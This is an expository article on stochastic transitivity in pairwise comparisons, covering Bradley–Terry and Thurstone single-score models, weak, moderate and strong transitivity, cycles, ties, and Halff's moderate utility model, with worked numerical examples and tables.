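# Stochastic transitivity and models of intransitive comparisons

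## Comparison probabilities and the single-score assumption

Stochastic transitivity is a property of contests between two options at a time. In its simplest form, it means that if a usually beats b, and b usually beats c, then a usually beats c. The options can be chess players, election candidates, brands of coffee or chatbot answers to the same question, and "beats" means winning the game or getting the judge's vote. Most statistical models of such data have this property built in, because they give each option a single quality score and compute every probability from the difference between two scores. The single-score assumption is convenient and often roughly right, but sometimes it is plainly wrong. For example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. Models of intransitive comparisons either drop the single score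 or add to it.

### The comparison matrix and log-odds

Take a set of options and write P(a,b) for the probability that a beats b. If there are no draws, one of the two must win, so P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. The table of all these probabilities is the comparison matrix. Here is one for three options, in which each row gives the chances of the option on the left:

| | against a | against b | against c |
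|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The diagonal entries are 1/2 by convention, and the entries below the diagonal follow from those above it. A matrix for n options therefore has n(n−1)/2 free entries, which is three in this table and 4,950 for a hundred options. People observe only wins and losses, not the probabilities themselves, and often most pairs have never been compared.

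Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract, so statisticians often work with the log-odds, log(P(a,b) / P(b,a)). A probability of 0.80 gives odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. An even match has log-odds of zero, and swapping the two options flips the sign. A table of log-odds is therefore skew-symmetric, meaning entry (a,b) is minus entry (b,a). In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) estimate this table, since the logistic function converts its entries back into probabilities.

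### One score per option

A single-score model fills the whole comparison matrix from one score s per option:

P(a,b) = F(s(a) − s(b))

The link function F turns a score difference into a probability. Under the usual conditions, given in *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), F is continuous and strictly increasing and satisfies F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so equal scores give a probability of 1/2. Most of the literature uses one of two choices of F.

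Bradley–Terry (logistic link): P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b))))

Thurstone's Case V (normal link): P(a,b) = Φ(s(a) − s(b)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of a over b are s(a) − s(b). Ernst Zermelo derived it for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses from wine tasting to journal citations, and the Elo rating in chess is closely related. The formula is also used to train chatbots. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers collect human judgments between pairs of responses and fit a reward model, a function that gives each response one score, using the formula to link scores to judgments.

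The psychologist L. L. Thurstone came to his version from the study of perception, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that an option makes a slightly different impression each time a judge considers it. The impressions scatter around a central value, the option's score, and the judge picks whichever option makes the stronger impression on that occasion. Thurstone's general law lets each option have its own amount of scatter. Case V is the special case in which the scatter is normal, equally wide for every option and uncorrelated between options. The difference between two impressions is then normal too, which gives the formula above with a suitable choice of unit. Replacing the normal distribution with the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, gives Bradley–Terry instead, as Makhijani and Ugander (2018) point out in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive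 Pairwise Comparisons*.

A model that gives each option a single score needs few parameters. Only score differences matter, so n options need n − 1 free numbers. For 100 options, that is 99 numbers, compared with 4,950 if each pair has its own probability. The scores also yield a prediction for two players who have never met, provided that a chain of games connects them. Makhijani and Ugander note that there is no basis for such a prediction when each pair has a separate free probability.

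Under a single-score model, some entries of the matrix completely determine others. Suppose P(a,b) = 0.8 and P(b,c) = 0.7, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds add, so the odds multiply to give 4 × 7/3 = 28/3, or about 9.3 to 1, which makes P(a,c) = 28/31, about 0.90. This calculation uses no data on a against c. If a beats c only 75% of the time, the model cannot fit all three numbers. Under Case V the same two inputs give about 0.91, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data very similarly. The choice of link matters much less here than the decision to use a single score.

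Hamilton and colleagues recount an argument for multiplying odds that Jech published in 1983. Suppose a and c can never meet, but each can play b. If a beats b and b beats c, a is credited with a win over c, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If b beats a and c beats b, c is credited with a win over a, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In all other cases, neither is credited. The ratio of credited wins is 0.56 to 0.06, which is again 28 to 3. Jech thought this was the one correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". Their criticism is fair, because the argument shows what to guess about a and c when b is the only evidence, and a and c may have played each other.

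The multiplication rule is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. If the log-odds add along every chain, and s(a) is the log-odds of a over any fixed reference option r, then the log-odds of a over b equal s(a) − s(b), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Other links replace multiplication with a different rule. But under any link, when a scores above b and b above c, the gap from a to c is larger than either of the smaller gaps, so P(a,c) is at least as large as both P(a,b) and P(b,c).

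### Noise, cycles, and rankings that no score fits

A single score can produce loops in a set of results, so loops alone are not evidence against one. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds exactly, with the probabilities just computed, and each pair of players meets once. The chance that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.097, or about 0.054. The loop in the other direction has the same chance, which is another way of stating the multiplication rule. About 11 round-robins in a hundred therefore end in a loop, even though the underlying order is clear. For three equal players, one in four does. These loops come from noise in individual results, which averages out over many games. A person who picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday shows the same kind of noise, which is also compatible with a single score.

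A cycle is a set of options a, b and c for which P(a,b), P(b,c) and P(c,a) are all above 1/2, or a longer loop of the same kind. It is a property of the probabilities themselves, so more data will only confirm it. No single-score model can represent a cycle, whatever its link function, because P(a,b) above 1/2 requires s(a) > s(b), and the full loop would therefore require s(a) > s(b) > s(c) > s(a), which is impossible.

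It would be a mistake to conclude that a matrix without cycles must fit some single-score model. Let P(a,b) = 0.8, P(b,c) = 0.7 and P(a,c) = 0.6. The order is a, then b, then c, and every pair agrees with it. Yet a single score would need P(a,c) to be at least 0.8. (Had it been 0.85, Bradley–Terry would still have failed, since it demands 0.90, but some other link could have matched all three numbers.)

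A matrix can pass this test on every three options and still not fit any link function. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars, numbered from most to least comfortable, whose fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some noise. When comfort decides, car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. Car 2 always beats car 4 because their fuel economies differ by 12 kilometres per litre.

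No set of scores can produce these probabilities. Since 6/8 exceeds 5/8, s(1) − s(2) must exceed s(3) − s(4), which means s(1) − s(3) must exceed s(2) − s(4). Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but the probabilities are 7/8 and 1. The contradiction does not depend on car 2 being certain to win, since it would remain if the 1 were 0.95. Shah and colleagues prove that for any number of options from four upwards, there are matrices with a perfectly consistent ranking whose average squared distance from every single-score model stays above a constant that does not depend on the number of options.

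Reports of "intransitivity" in real data are often unclear about which of these failures occurred. Lee and Chen fitted a flexible model to professional matches of *StarCraft II*, a strategy video game, and found that more than 70% of player triplets violated their transitivity condition. This is strong evidence against a single score in that game, but it is not a count of rock-paper-scissors cycles. A triplet violates the condition whenever one player does at least as well against the stronger of the other two as against the weaker, which can happen without a cycle.

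### Where cycles come from

The classic source of cycles is pooling people who rank the options differently. Suppose a third of a population ranks three options a, b, c from best to worst, another third ranks them b, c, a, and the last third c, a, b. Let P(a,b) be the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers a to b. The first and third groups prefer a to b, so P(a,b) = 2/3. The first and second prefer b to c, so P(b,c) = 2/3. The second and third prefer c to a, so P(c,a) = 2/3. The pooled probabilities form a cycle even though every person is consistent and nobody makes a mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in the eighteenth century as a problem for majority voting.

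If each person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the three probabilities fall from 0.67 to 0.63, but the cycle remains, so a single score still cannot represent these preferences. Fitting Bradley–Terry to this population, with equally many questions about each pair, gives three equal scores by symmetry. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, even though each has a clear majority.

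However, pooling people with consistent rankings cannot push all three probabilities in the loop above 2/3, because each person can agree with at most two of the three preferences. In rock-paper-scissors all three probabilities are 1, so pooling cannot explain it. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) makes the same distinction, dividing the common explanations into mixtures of consistent orders and attributes of the particular matchup, such as several skills or strategies.

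Makhijani and Ugander offer a neat case of the second kind. Give each player three skills, and let a match go to whoever comes out ahead on at least two of them. In football terms the skills might be attack, defence and endurance:

| | attack | defence | endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| team 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| team 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| team 3 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Team 1 is ahead of team 2 in attack and defence, team 2 is ahead of team 3 in defence and endurance, and team 3 is ahead of team 1 in attack and endurance. Each team's skills add up to the same total, so their overall ratings would be equal. If luck affects each skill separately, through a logistic link, each team beats the next in the cycle with probability of about 0.78, which already exceeds the limit for pooled rankings. Doubling all the skill numbers raises this probability to about 0.96, and larger multiples bring it arbitrarily close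 to 1.

Makhijani and Ugander counted cyclic triplets in the observed win rates of nine datasets and found few in all but one. Three of the seven elections had none, and 100 jokes rated online had 90 out of 161,700 possible triplets. The exception was *Super Street Fighter IV*, a fighting game with 35 characters in the data, which had 476 out of 6,545, or about 7%. Some of those will be noise around nearly even matchups. They attribute the general rarity of cycles to the fact that skills tend to go together, since serious competitors work on their weaknesses. That explanation seems sufficient for sports, but it gives no reason to expect cycles to be rare in opinions.

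### When there is a best option

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with probability above 1/2. Option a in the table at the start and car 1 are both Condorcet winners. The population with three rankings has none, since each option loses to another by two to one. A cycle does not always rule out a Condorcet winner. A fourth option that beat a, b and c would be one, and the cycle among those three would affect only the order below first place. But if there are finitely many options, no pair is exactly even and there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Every option then loses to some other option, so repeatedly moving from an option to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an option already visited.

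A single-score model always has an option or a tie at the top, whether or not the population has a Condorcet winner. Anyone who doubts the single-score assumption must decide how much structure to keep. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) arranges the possible assumptions from strictest to loosest. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models belong to the single-score family, which lies within the broader classes defined by strong, moderate and weak stochastic transitivity. These three conditions place progressively weaker requirements on P(a,c) when a beats b and b beats c. The broadest class places no restriction on the matrix. A looser assumption fits more kinds of data but may leave too little structure to estimate the matrix from a few noisy contests. It therefore matters how accurate an estimate can be under each assumption, and whether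 a model can represent cycles with far fewer than n(n−1)/2 numbers. When every option loses to some other, one way to choose is to pick at random, with weights such that the pick wins at least half the time, on average, against any option. This distribution is called the von Neumann winner.

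## Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity defined

Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity share a premise: a beats b at least half the time, and b beats c at least half the time. They differ in how often a must then beat c. For any three options with P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 and P(b,c) ≥ 1/2:

Weak (WST): P(a,c) ≥ 1/2

Moderate (MST): P(a,c) ≥ the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c)

Strong (SST): P(a,c) ≥ the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c)

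SST implies MST, and MST implies WST, because the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c) is at least as big as the smaller, and the smaller is at least 1/2 by the premise.

The implications do not run the other way. Fix P(a,b) = 0.8 and P(b,c) = 0.7, and vary the third probability:

| P(a,c) | WST | MST | SST | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | no | no |
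| 0.85 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 28/31, about 0.90 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

When the probability of choosing a over c is 0.85, another link function works. If a, b and c have scores 1, 0.4 and 0, the score differences are 0.4 for b over c, 0.6 for a over b, and 1 for a over c. Any link function that equals 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 at those differences reproduces the whole matrix.

### Origins

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, wanted to measure utility in people who do not always make the same choice from the same two options. They looked for a function u such that P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). This amounts to a single-score model whose link function nobody has specified. If such a function exists, the probabilities must satisfy what they called the quadruple condition:

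if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d)

The reason is simple algebra, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).

Davidson and Marschak used choices between wagers to test WST and SST, which are the quadruple condition's consequences for three options at a time, rather than the condition itself. They credited both names to Vail, who had written a seminar paper on utility in 1953. If d = c, then P(c,d) = 1/2 and the quadruple condition becomes "if P(a,b) ≥ 1/2, then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c)", which is equivalent to SST.

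According to He and Natenzon's *Moderate Utility*, Marschak attributed MST in 1960 to the economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and John Chipman. Later papers usually cite Fishburn's survey of the varieties of stochastic transitivity, *Binary choice probabilities* (1973), for the definitions.

### WST as a ranking by majority

We say that a ranks at least as high as b if P(a,b) ≥ 1/2. Because P(a,b) and P(b,a) add up to 1, this relation holds in at least one direction for every pair. WST requires the relation to be transitive. A transitive relation that covers every pair is a ranking, possibly with ties, so WST means that the majority results for all pairs are consistent with a single ranking.

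With finitely many options, one can then give each a number so that a's number is at least as large as b's exactly when P(a,b) ≥ 1/2. Block and Marschak wrote about this "weak utility" model in 1960. The numbers record only the order of the options, so the differences between them have no meaning, unlike the score differences in a Bradley–Terry model.

When no pair is exactly even, WST is equivalent to the absence of cycles. A violation would need P(a,b) and P(b,c) above 1/2 and P(a,c) below it, which is a cycle of three. Ruling out cycles of three also rules out longer ones. For example, if a beats b, b beats c and c beats d, then a must beat c, and therefore also d, so d cannot beat a to complete a cycle of four.

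### SST as agreement between opponents

Under an equivalent definition of SST, if a ranks above b, then a does at least as well as b against every third option. In a chess club that satisfied SST, people could compare two players by their results against any third player, and every choice of third player would give the same order or a tie.

Here is the proof that the two formulations agree when no two different options are exactly even.

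Start from SST, and suppose P(a,b) > 1/2. Take any third option c. There are three cases:

- If P(b,c) > 1/2, SST applied to the chain a, b, c gives P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c).
- If P(b,c) < 1/2 and P(a,c) > 1/2, then P(a,c) is plainly the larger.
- If both are below 1/2, then c beats a and a beats b. SST applied to the chain c, a, b gives P(c,b) ≥ P(c,a), which is the same as P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c).

For the other direction, suppose the higher-ranked of two options always does at least as well against any third, and let a beat b and b beat c. Since a ranks above b, it does at least as well against c, so P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c). Since b ranks above c, it does at least as well against a, so P(b,a) ≥ P(c,a), which means P(a,c) ≥ P(a,b). P(a,c) is therefore at least as large as both P(a,b) and P(b,c).

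For a chain a, b, c, the three conditions differ in how many of two comparisons must come out in the right order. The first compares a and b by their results against c, and the second compares b and c by their results against a. SST requires both to come out in the right order, MST requires at least one, and WST requires neither. With P(a,c) = 0.75, only the second comparison fails, because c wins 25% of its contests with a while b wins only 20%, even though b ranks above c. With P(a,c) = 0.6, both fail, because c wins 40% against a while b wins 20%, and a wins only 60% against c while b wins 70%.

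SST also has a visual form. List the options from strongest to weakest, and the comparison matrix becomes monotone. This is the matrix with P(a,c) = 0.85:

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The values in each row rise from left to right because the opponents get weaker, and the values in each column fall from top to bottom. If 0.85 were 0.75, a's row would rise to 0.80 and then drop.

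Statisticians often take this picture as the definition. Shah and colleagues say that a matrix satisfies SST if the options can be ordered so that, whenever a comes before b, P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c) for every c. Without ties, this is the same condition. If a comes before b, then P(a,b) ≥ P(b,b) = 1/2, so a wins at least half the time against b, and the order must be the majority ranking.

### Ties

The definitions differ when there are ties. Suppose SST holds in its original form for every chain of three, and P(a,b) is exactly 1/2. Then a ranks at least as high as b, and b ranks at least as high as a. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, proves that the comparison of rows also holds for ties, so P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c) and P(b,c) ≥ P(a,c) for every c. Two options that tie must therefore have identical rows. The same is true in a single-score model, because options that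 tie have equal scores, and options with equal scores have the same probabilities against every option.

The sorted-matrix definition has no such consequence, because it requires only that some ordering works. Shah and colleagues use a matrix of this kind, made up of three blocks of options. With one option per block it reads:

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
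| b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The entries rise along each row and fall down each column, so the matrix is sorted. But b beats a half the time and a always beats c, so SST in its original form would require b to always beat c. Since b beats c only 75% of the time, SST fails, though MST and WST still hold.

WST can fail too. Suppose a ties with b, b ties with c, and a always beats c. The matrix is sorted in the order a, b, c. Yet c ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as a, so WST would require P(c,a) ≥ 1/2, when in fact it is zero. A judge who cannot notice small differences would produce exactly this pattern. Shah and colleagues build a seven-option matrix from such a rule, in which score differences of up to 0.25 give an even split and anything larger gives a certain win. The first three options have scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so their results are the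 ones just described. (The link function here is flat in places, so this is not a single-score model in the strict sense.)

Shah and colleagues define SST by sorting but MST and WST by chains of three options. They describe SST as clearly contained in the other two, but their own seven-option matrix is a counterexample. The error matters little for estimation theory, because a tiny change removes the ties from any sorted matrix. Mixing the matrix with a small amount of the one in which the higher-ranked option always wins keeps it sorted, removes every tie, and changes each entry by as little as one likes. When accuracy is measured by average squared error, the sorting and chain definitions of SST are practically interchangeable.

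Ryan explains that Fishburn had earlier studied a condition called weak independence, which requires that if a does strictly better than b against one opponent, then b does not do strictly better than a against any other. For a finite set of options, this is equivalent to being able to sort the matrix, because one of any two rows is at least as large as the other in every column. Ryan shows that SST implies both WST and weak independence, but that these two conditions together do not imply SST. For example, the three-block matrix above satisfies both but not SST.

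Ties matter more when the probabilities describe a person. He and Natenzon retell an example from L. J. Savage in which a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner then brings out an identical bicycle with a bell. The child would certainly take it over the plain bicycle, but still hesitates between it and the pony. If the child picks the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, the bicycle with the bell over the plain one every time, and the bicycle with the bell over the pony 60% of the time, the choices violate SST in its original form, which would require the last figure to be 100%.

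The sorted-matrix form accepts the same numbers when the pony is placed between the two bicycles. If the child picks the plain bicycle over the pony 51% of the time instead of 50%, the matrix fails SST under either definition, but at 49% it passes both. MST holds at all three values. Since so small a change can decide whether SST holds, it would be odd to read much psychology into the condition. The example is better taken as a reason to doubt that options with even odds are interchangeable.

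### Strict versions

A strict version of SST also requires P(a,c) to be strictly larger than P(a,b) and P(b,c) whenever both are above 1/2. In the running example, P(a,c) = 0.8 satisfies SST but not the strict version, and 0.81 satisfies both.

Every single-score model satisfies the strict version, since the score gap from a to c exceeds the gaps from a to b and from b to c. So even a matrix with only three options can satisfy SST without fitting any single-score model. Ryan adapts an example from Luce and Suppes in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with probability 2/3. Since b and c do equally well against a, a single-score model would have to give them equal scores, but b beats c two times out of three.

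Authors use these terms differently. Ryan follows Fishburn in calling this condition strict stochastic transitivity, but notes that Tversky and Russo called it "strong" in 1969. The definition of strong transitivity in He and Natenzon also includes the strict requirement. A count of "SST violations" can therefore include cases of equality that another author would accept.

MST also comes in two versions. He and Natenzon require P(a,c) to be strictly above the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c), unless all three probabilities are equal. If P(a,b) = 0.8 and P(b,c) = 0.7, then P(a,c) = 0.7 satisfies the usual definition but not theirs. If P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both 0.7, then P(a,c) = 0.7 satisfies both definitions. He and Natenzon note that no finite amount of data could separate the two versions, and they adopt the stricter one because it exactly characterises a family of choice models. SST implies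 this stricter version of MST, even without the strict requirement in SST itself. If P(a,b) and P(b,c) differ, P(a,c) is at least the larger and so strictly above the smaller. If they are equal, P(a,c) is either above them or equal to both.

WST does not need a separate strict version, because it already implies that if a beats b more than half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c more than half the time. Otherwise c would beat a at least half the time, and WST applied to b, c and a would mean that b beats a at least half the time, which contradicts the assumption. Whether the premise includes ties does matter. The judge who cannot notice small differences violates WST as defined above but would satisfy a definition that applies only when both P(a,b) and P(b,c) exceed 1/2.

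### Linear stochastic transitivity

Some authors call the single-score model linear stochastic transitivity. It is the strongest of the conditions. WST, MST and SST each consist of inequalities that one can check on three options at a time. These checks cannot establish linear stochastic transitivity, because it requires the quadruple condition, which compares two pairs that may have no option in common. For example, the matrix for the four cars described earlier satisfies SST but violates the quadruple condition.

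### What each condition leaves open

The conditions can be compared by what they imply about two options that have never been tested against each other. Suppose a beats b 80% of the time, and we know how often b beats c but have no data on a against c. The table gives the values of P(a,c) that each condition permits, first when c usually loses to b and then when c usually beats b.

| | b beats c 70% of the time | c beats b 70% of the time |
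|---|---|---|
| WST | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| MST | 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| SST | 0.8 to 1 | above 0.5, up to 0.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.90 | 0.63 |

When P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, all three transitivity conditions require P(a,c) to be at least 1/2, and none sets an upper limit on it. WST allows P(a,c) to be much lower than the other two probabilities. He and Natenzon note that if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both 0.95, WST still permits P(a,c) = 0.51, while MST requires at least 0.95.

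When a and c both beat b, WST implies nothing about the missing pair. MST rules out a heavy defeat for a but doesn't determine whether a or c is the favourite. Under SST, a must be the favourite because it has the better record against b. Since a beats c and c beats b, SST also requires P(a,b) to be at least as large as P(a,c), so P(a,c) can be at most 0.8. This second case is common in practice, because two strong players who have never met will often have beaten the same weaker ones.

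He and Natenzon measure the differences another way, by counting the possible orders of the probabilities by size, with the options numbered from strongest to weakest and no two probabilities equal. Three options have three probabilities, which can fall in six orders. WST permits all six, because it constrains only which side of 1/2 each probability lies on. MST permits four, and SST permits only the two in which P(1,3) is the largest. With four options, WST permits 720 orders, MST fewer than a quarter of those, and SST just 16. As the number of options grows, the share of WST's orders that MST permits shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of MST's orders that SST permits.

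SST is still far from a single-score model in one respect, although these counts make the two look close. SST lets each pair's probability vary separately, as long as the probabilities stay in order along each row and column.

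## Which models of choice satisfy which condition

A model that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity (SST) gives each option one value, but it can combine two values in some way other than subtraction. It can't account for how similar the options are. People find similar options easier to compare, so some ordinary choices violate SST. Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) allows similarity to affect the comparison, and many models that economists and psychologists use satisfy it.

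### One value per option

David Krantz described the general form of a one-value model in 1964. Each option has a value u, and

P(a,b) = G(u(a), u(b))

where G strictly increases with the first value and strictly decreases with the second. The name for this condition is simple scalability. The single-score model is the special case in which G depends only on the difference u(a) − u(b).

Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, gives a formula that is simply scalable but fits no link function. The values lie between 0 and 1, and when u(a) ≥ u(b):

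P(a,b) = 1/2 + u(a)² × (u(a) − u(b)) / 2

A gap of a given size therefore matters more between two good options than between two poor ones. If options a, b, c and d have values 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0, then a beats b with probability 0.5625, and c beats d with the same probability. The quadruple condition would then require a to beat c exactly as often as b beats d, but these probabilities are 0.75 and 0.83.

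In 2015, Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki proved an exact test for score differences in finite matrices without probabilities of 0 or 1, according to He and Natenzon. Shuffling the first members of any list of pairs among themselves, and the second members among themselves, does not change the sum of the score differences. The old pairs therefore cannot all have probabilities at least as high as the new pairs in their places, with at least one strictly higher. A matrix fits a single-score model exactly when no list breaks this rule.

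Simple scalability is easier to check, because it involves only a few options at a time. Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that it is equivalent to each of these conditions:

- Strict SST.
- Substitutability: P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 exactly when P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c), whatever the third option c.
- Independence: if a does at least as well as b against one opponent, it does at least as well against every opponent.

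Ryan gives a short proof that substitutability implies such values exist. The proof takes any option r as a reference and defines u(a) as P(a,r). If two options have the same value, substitutability implies that they tie with each other and so do equally well against every opponent. P(a,b) therefore depends only on the values of a and b. If one option has a higher value than another, it beats the other more than half the time and does strictly better against every opponent, so G increases in its first argument and decreases in its second.

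In their review of choice research, *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) describe SST as equivalent to independence, but this is true only of strict SST. The earlier example in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with probability 2/3, satisfies ordinary SST but not independence.

Ordinary SST corresponds to a slightly looser formula, which Ryan identified. Peter Fishburn had characterised a still looser one in 1973. For finitely many options, the equivalences are:

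| Requirements on P(a,b) = G(u(a), u(b)) | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|
| G is strictly monotone in both values | strict SST |
| G may be flat in places, but u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 | SST |
| G may be flat in places, and u need not follow the majority ranking | the matrix can be sorted |

The same holds for infinitely many options if one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. For larger sets, Fishburn constructed an example that satisfies SST but has no such values.

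### Paris, Rome and a small bonus

In 1972, Tversky used a choice of holidays, a variant of the bicycle and pony example, to show what is wrong with models that give each option a single value. A person who cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome picks each half the time. The person almost always chooses Paris plus a small cash bonus over plain Paris, say 98% of the time. But the bonus hardly affects the choice between Paris and Rome, so the person chooses Paris with the bonus over Rome only, say, 54% of the time.

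SST requires Paris with the bonus to be chosen over Rome at least 98% of the time, since it is chosen over Paris alone that often and Paris is chosen over Rome at least half the time. No choice of G avoids this requirement. If Paris and Rome tie, they have the same value, so Paris with the bonus must be chosen over Rome as often as over Paris alone.

In the bicycle example, a slight preference for the pony removed the violation of SST. A 51 to 49 preference for Rome does the same here, but only if the bonus is attached to Paris. If it is attached to Rome instead, Rome with the bonus beats plain Rome 98% of the time, and Rome beats Paris 51% of the time, so SST requires Rome with the bonus to beat Paris at least 98% of the time. Adding the bonus to whichever city is slightly ahead produces a violation. The problem therefore doesn't depend on exact ties, though the bicycle example alone might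 suggest that it does.

### Dividing by a distance

Henry Halff proposed a remedy in 1976, which economists now call the moderate utility model:

P(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b))

F is a link function as before, and d(a,b) is a distance between the two options. This distance is positive for different options, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c). For a given difference in utility, a larger distance moves the probability towards 1/2. If all distances equal 1, the formula reduces to the single-score model.

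Here is the holiday example with a normal link:

| | utility difference | distance | ratio | probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris with bonus over Paris | 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Paris over Rome | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Paris with bonus over Rome | 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

The bonus is worth 0.1 in both comparisons that involve it. It decides the comparison with plain Paris because the two trips are otherwise identical.

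He and Natenzon proved that a matrix over finitely many options fits this formula if and only if it satisfies MST, in their slightly stricter version. Halff had already shown that the formula implies the usual version. To see why, think of u as altitude and d as the length of a path, so that the ratio is the steepness of the descent. Suppose a is higher than b, and b is higher than c. If you walk from a to b and then to c, your average steepness lies between the steepness of the two legs, so it is at least that of the gentler leg. The direct path from a to c drops by the same height and is no longer than the detour, so it is at least as steep:

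(u(a) − u(c)) / d(a,c) ≥ ((u(a) − u(b)) + (u(b) − u(c))) / (d(a,b) + d(b,c))

Since F is increasing, P(a,c) is at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c). If the ratio of utility difference to distance is not the same for (a,b) and (b,c), the average of the two ratios is strictly above the smaller one. P(a,c) is then strictly above the smaller of the two probabilities, which gives He and Natenzon's version.

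To prove the converse, He and Natenzon construct utilities and distances from any matrix that satisfies MST. In the running example, P(a,b) = 0.8, P(b,c) = 0.7 and P(a,c) = 0.75. They take the utilities from the majority ranking, so a, b and c get 3, 2 and 1. They then set each distance equal to the utility difference times a multiplier, which is larger for pairs that are closer to even. The multipliers are 8 for a and b, 10 for b and c, and 9 for a and c, so the distances are 8, 10 and 2 × 9 = 18. The ratios of utility difference to distance are 1/8, 1/10 and 1/9, which are in the same order as the probabilities, so some increasing F fits all three.

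These distances just satisfy the triangle inequality, since 18 = 8 + 10. If P(a,c) were 0.6, which violates MST, the pair a and c would be the closest to even and get the largest multiplier. The distances would then be 8, 9 and 20, and 20 is more than 8 + 9. Choosing other numbers would not help, because the utility differences add up along the chain. The triangle inequality therefore holds only if the multiplier for a and c is at most a weighted average of the other two, which is impossible if it is larger than both. When MST holds, the multiplier for a and c is smaller than at least one of the others. He and Natenzon space the multipliers so that this is always enough to satisfy the inequality, however many options there are.

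If d does not have to obey the triangle inequality, the three distances between a set of three options can be 8, 9 and 20. He and Natenzon show that without the triangle inequality, the formula fits exactly the matrices of choice probabilities that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The triangle inequality therefore accounts for the whole difference between weak and moderate stochastic transitivity.

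By the theorem, any matrix that satisfies MST has suitable utilities and distances, so a good fit alone is no evidence that similarity affected the choices. One can still infer a few facts about d from the probabilities. If P(a,b) > P(a,c) > P(b,c) ≥ 1/2, then b must be closer to a than c is. In the holiday example, Paris with the bonus must be closer to plain Paris than to Rome, as one would expect. To learn more from the model, one must tie d to something observable. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) does this by describing each option as a list of measurable attributes. Utility is a weighted sum of the attributes, and d is a version of straight-line distance in which attributes can count to different degrees. Choices then determine the utilities and distances up to three scale factors.

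### Models with a distance built in

Thurstone's general law, which allows the judge's impressions to have unequal scatter and to be correlated, is a moderate utility model. Economists call it a probit model with correlated errors. If X(a) is the impression that a makes, then

P(a,b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / SD(X(a) − X(b)))

where u is the average impression and SD is the standard deviation. That standard deviation is a distance. It obeys the triangle inequality because X(a) − X(c) is the sum of X(a) − X(b) and X(b) − X(c), and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. (One has to rule out two options whose impressions always differ by the same amount, since their distance would be zero.) All such models therefore satisfy MST.

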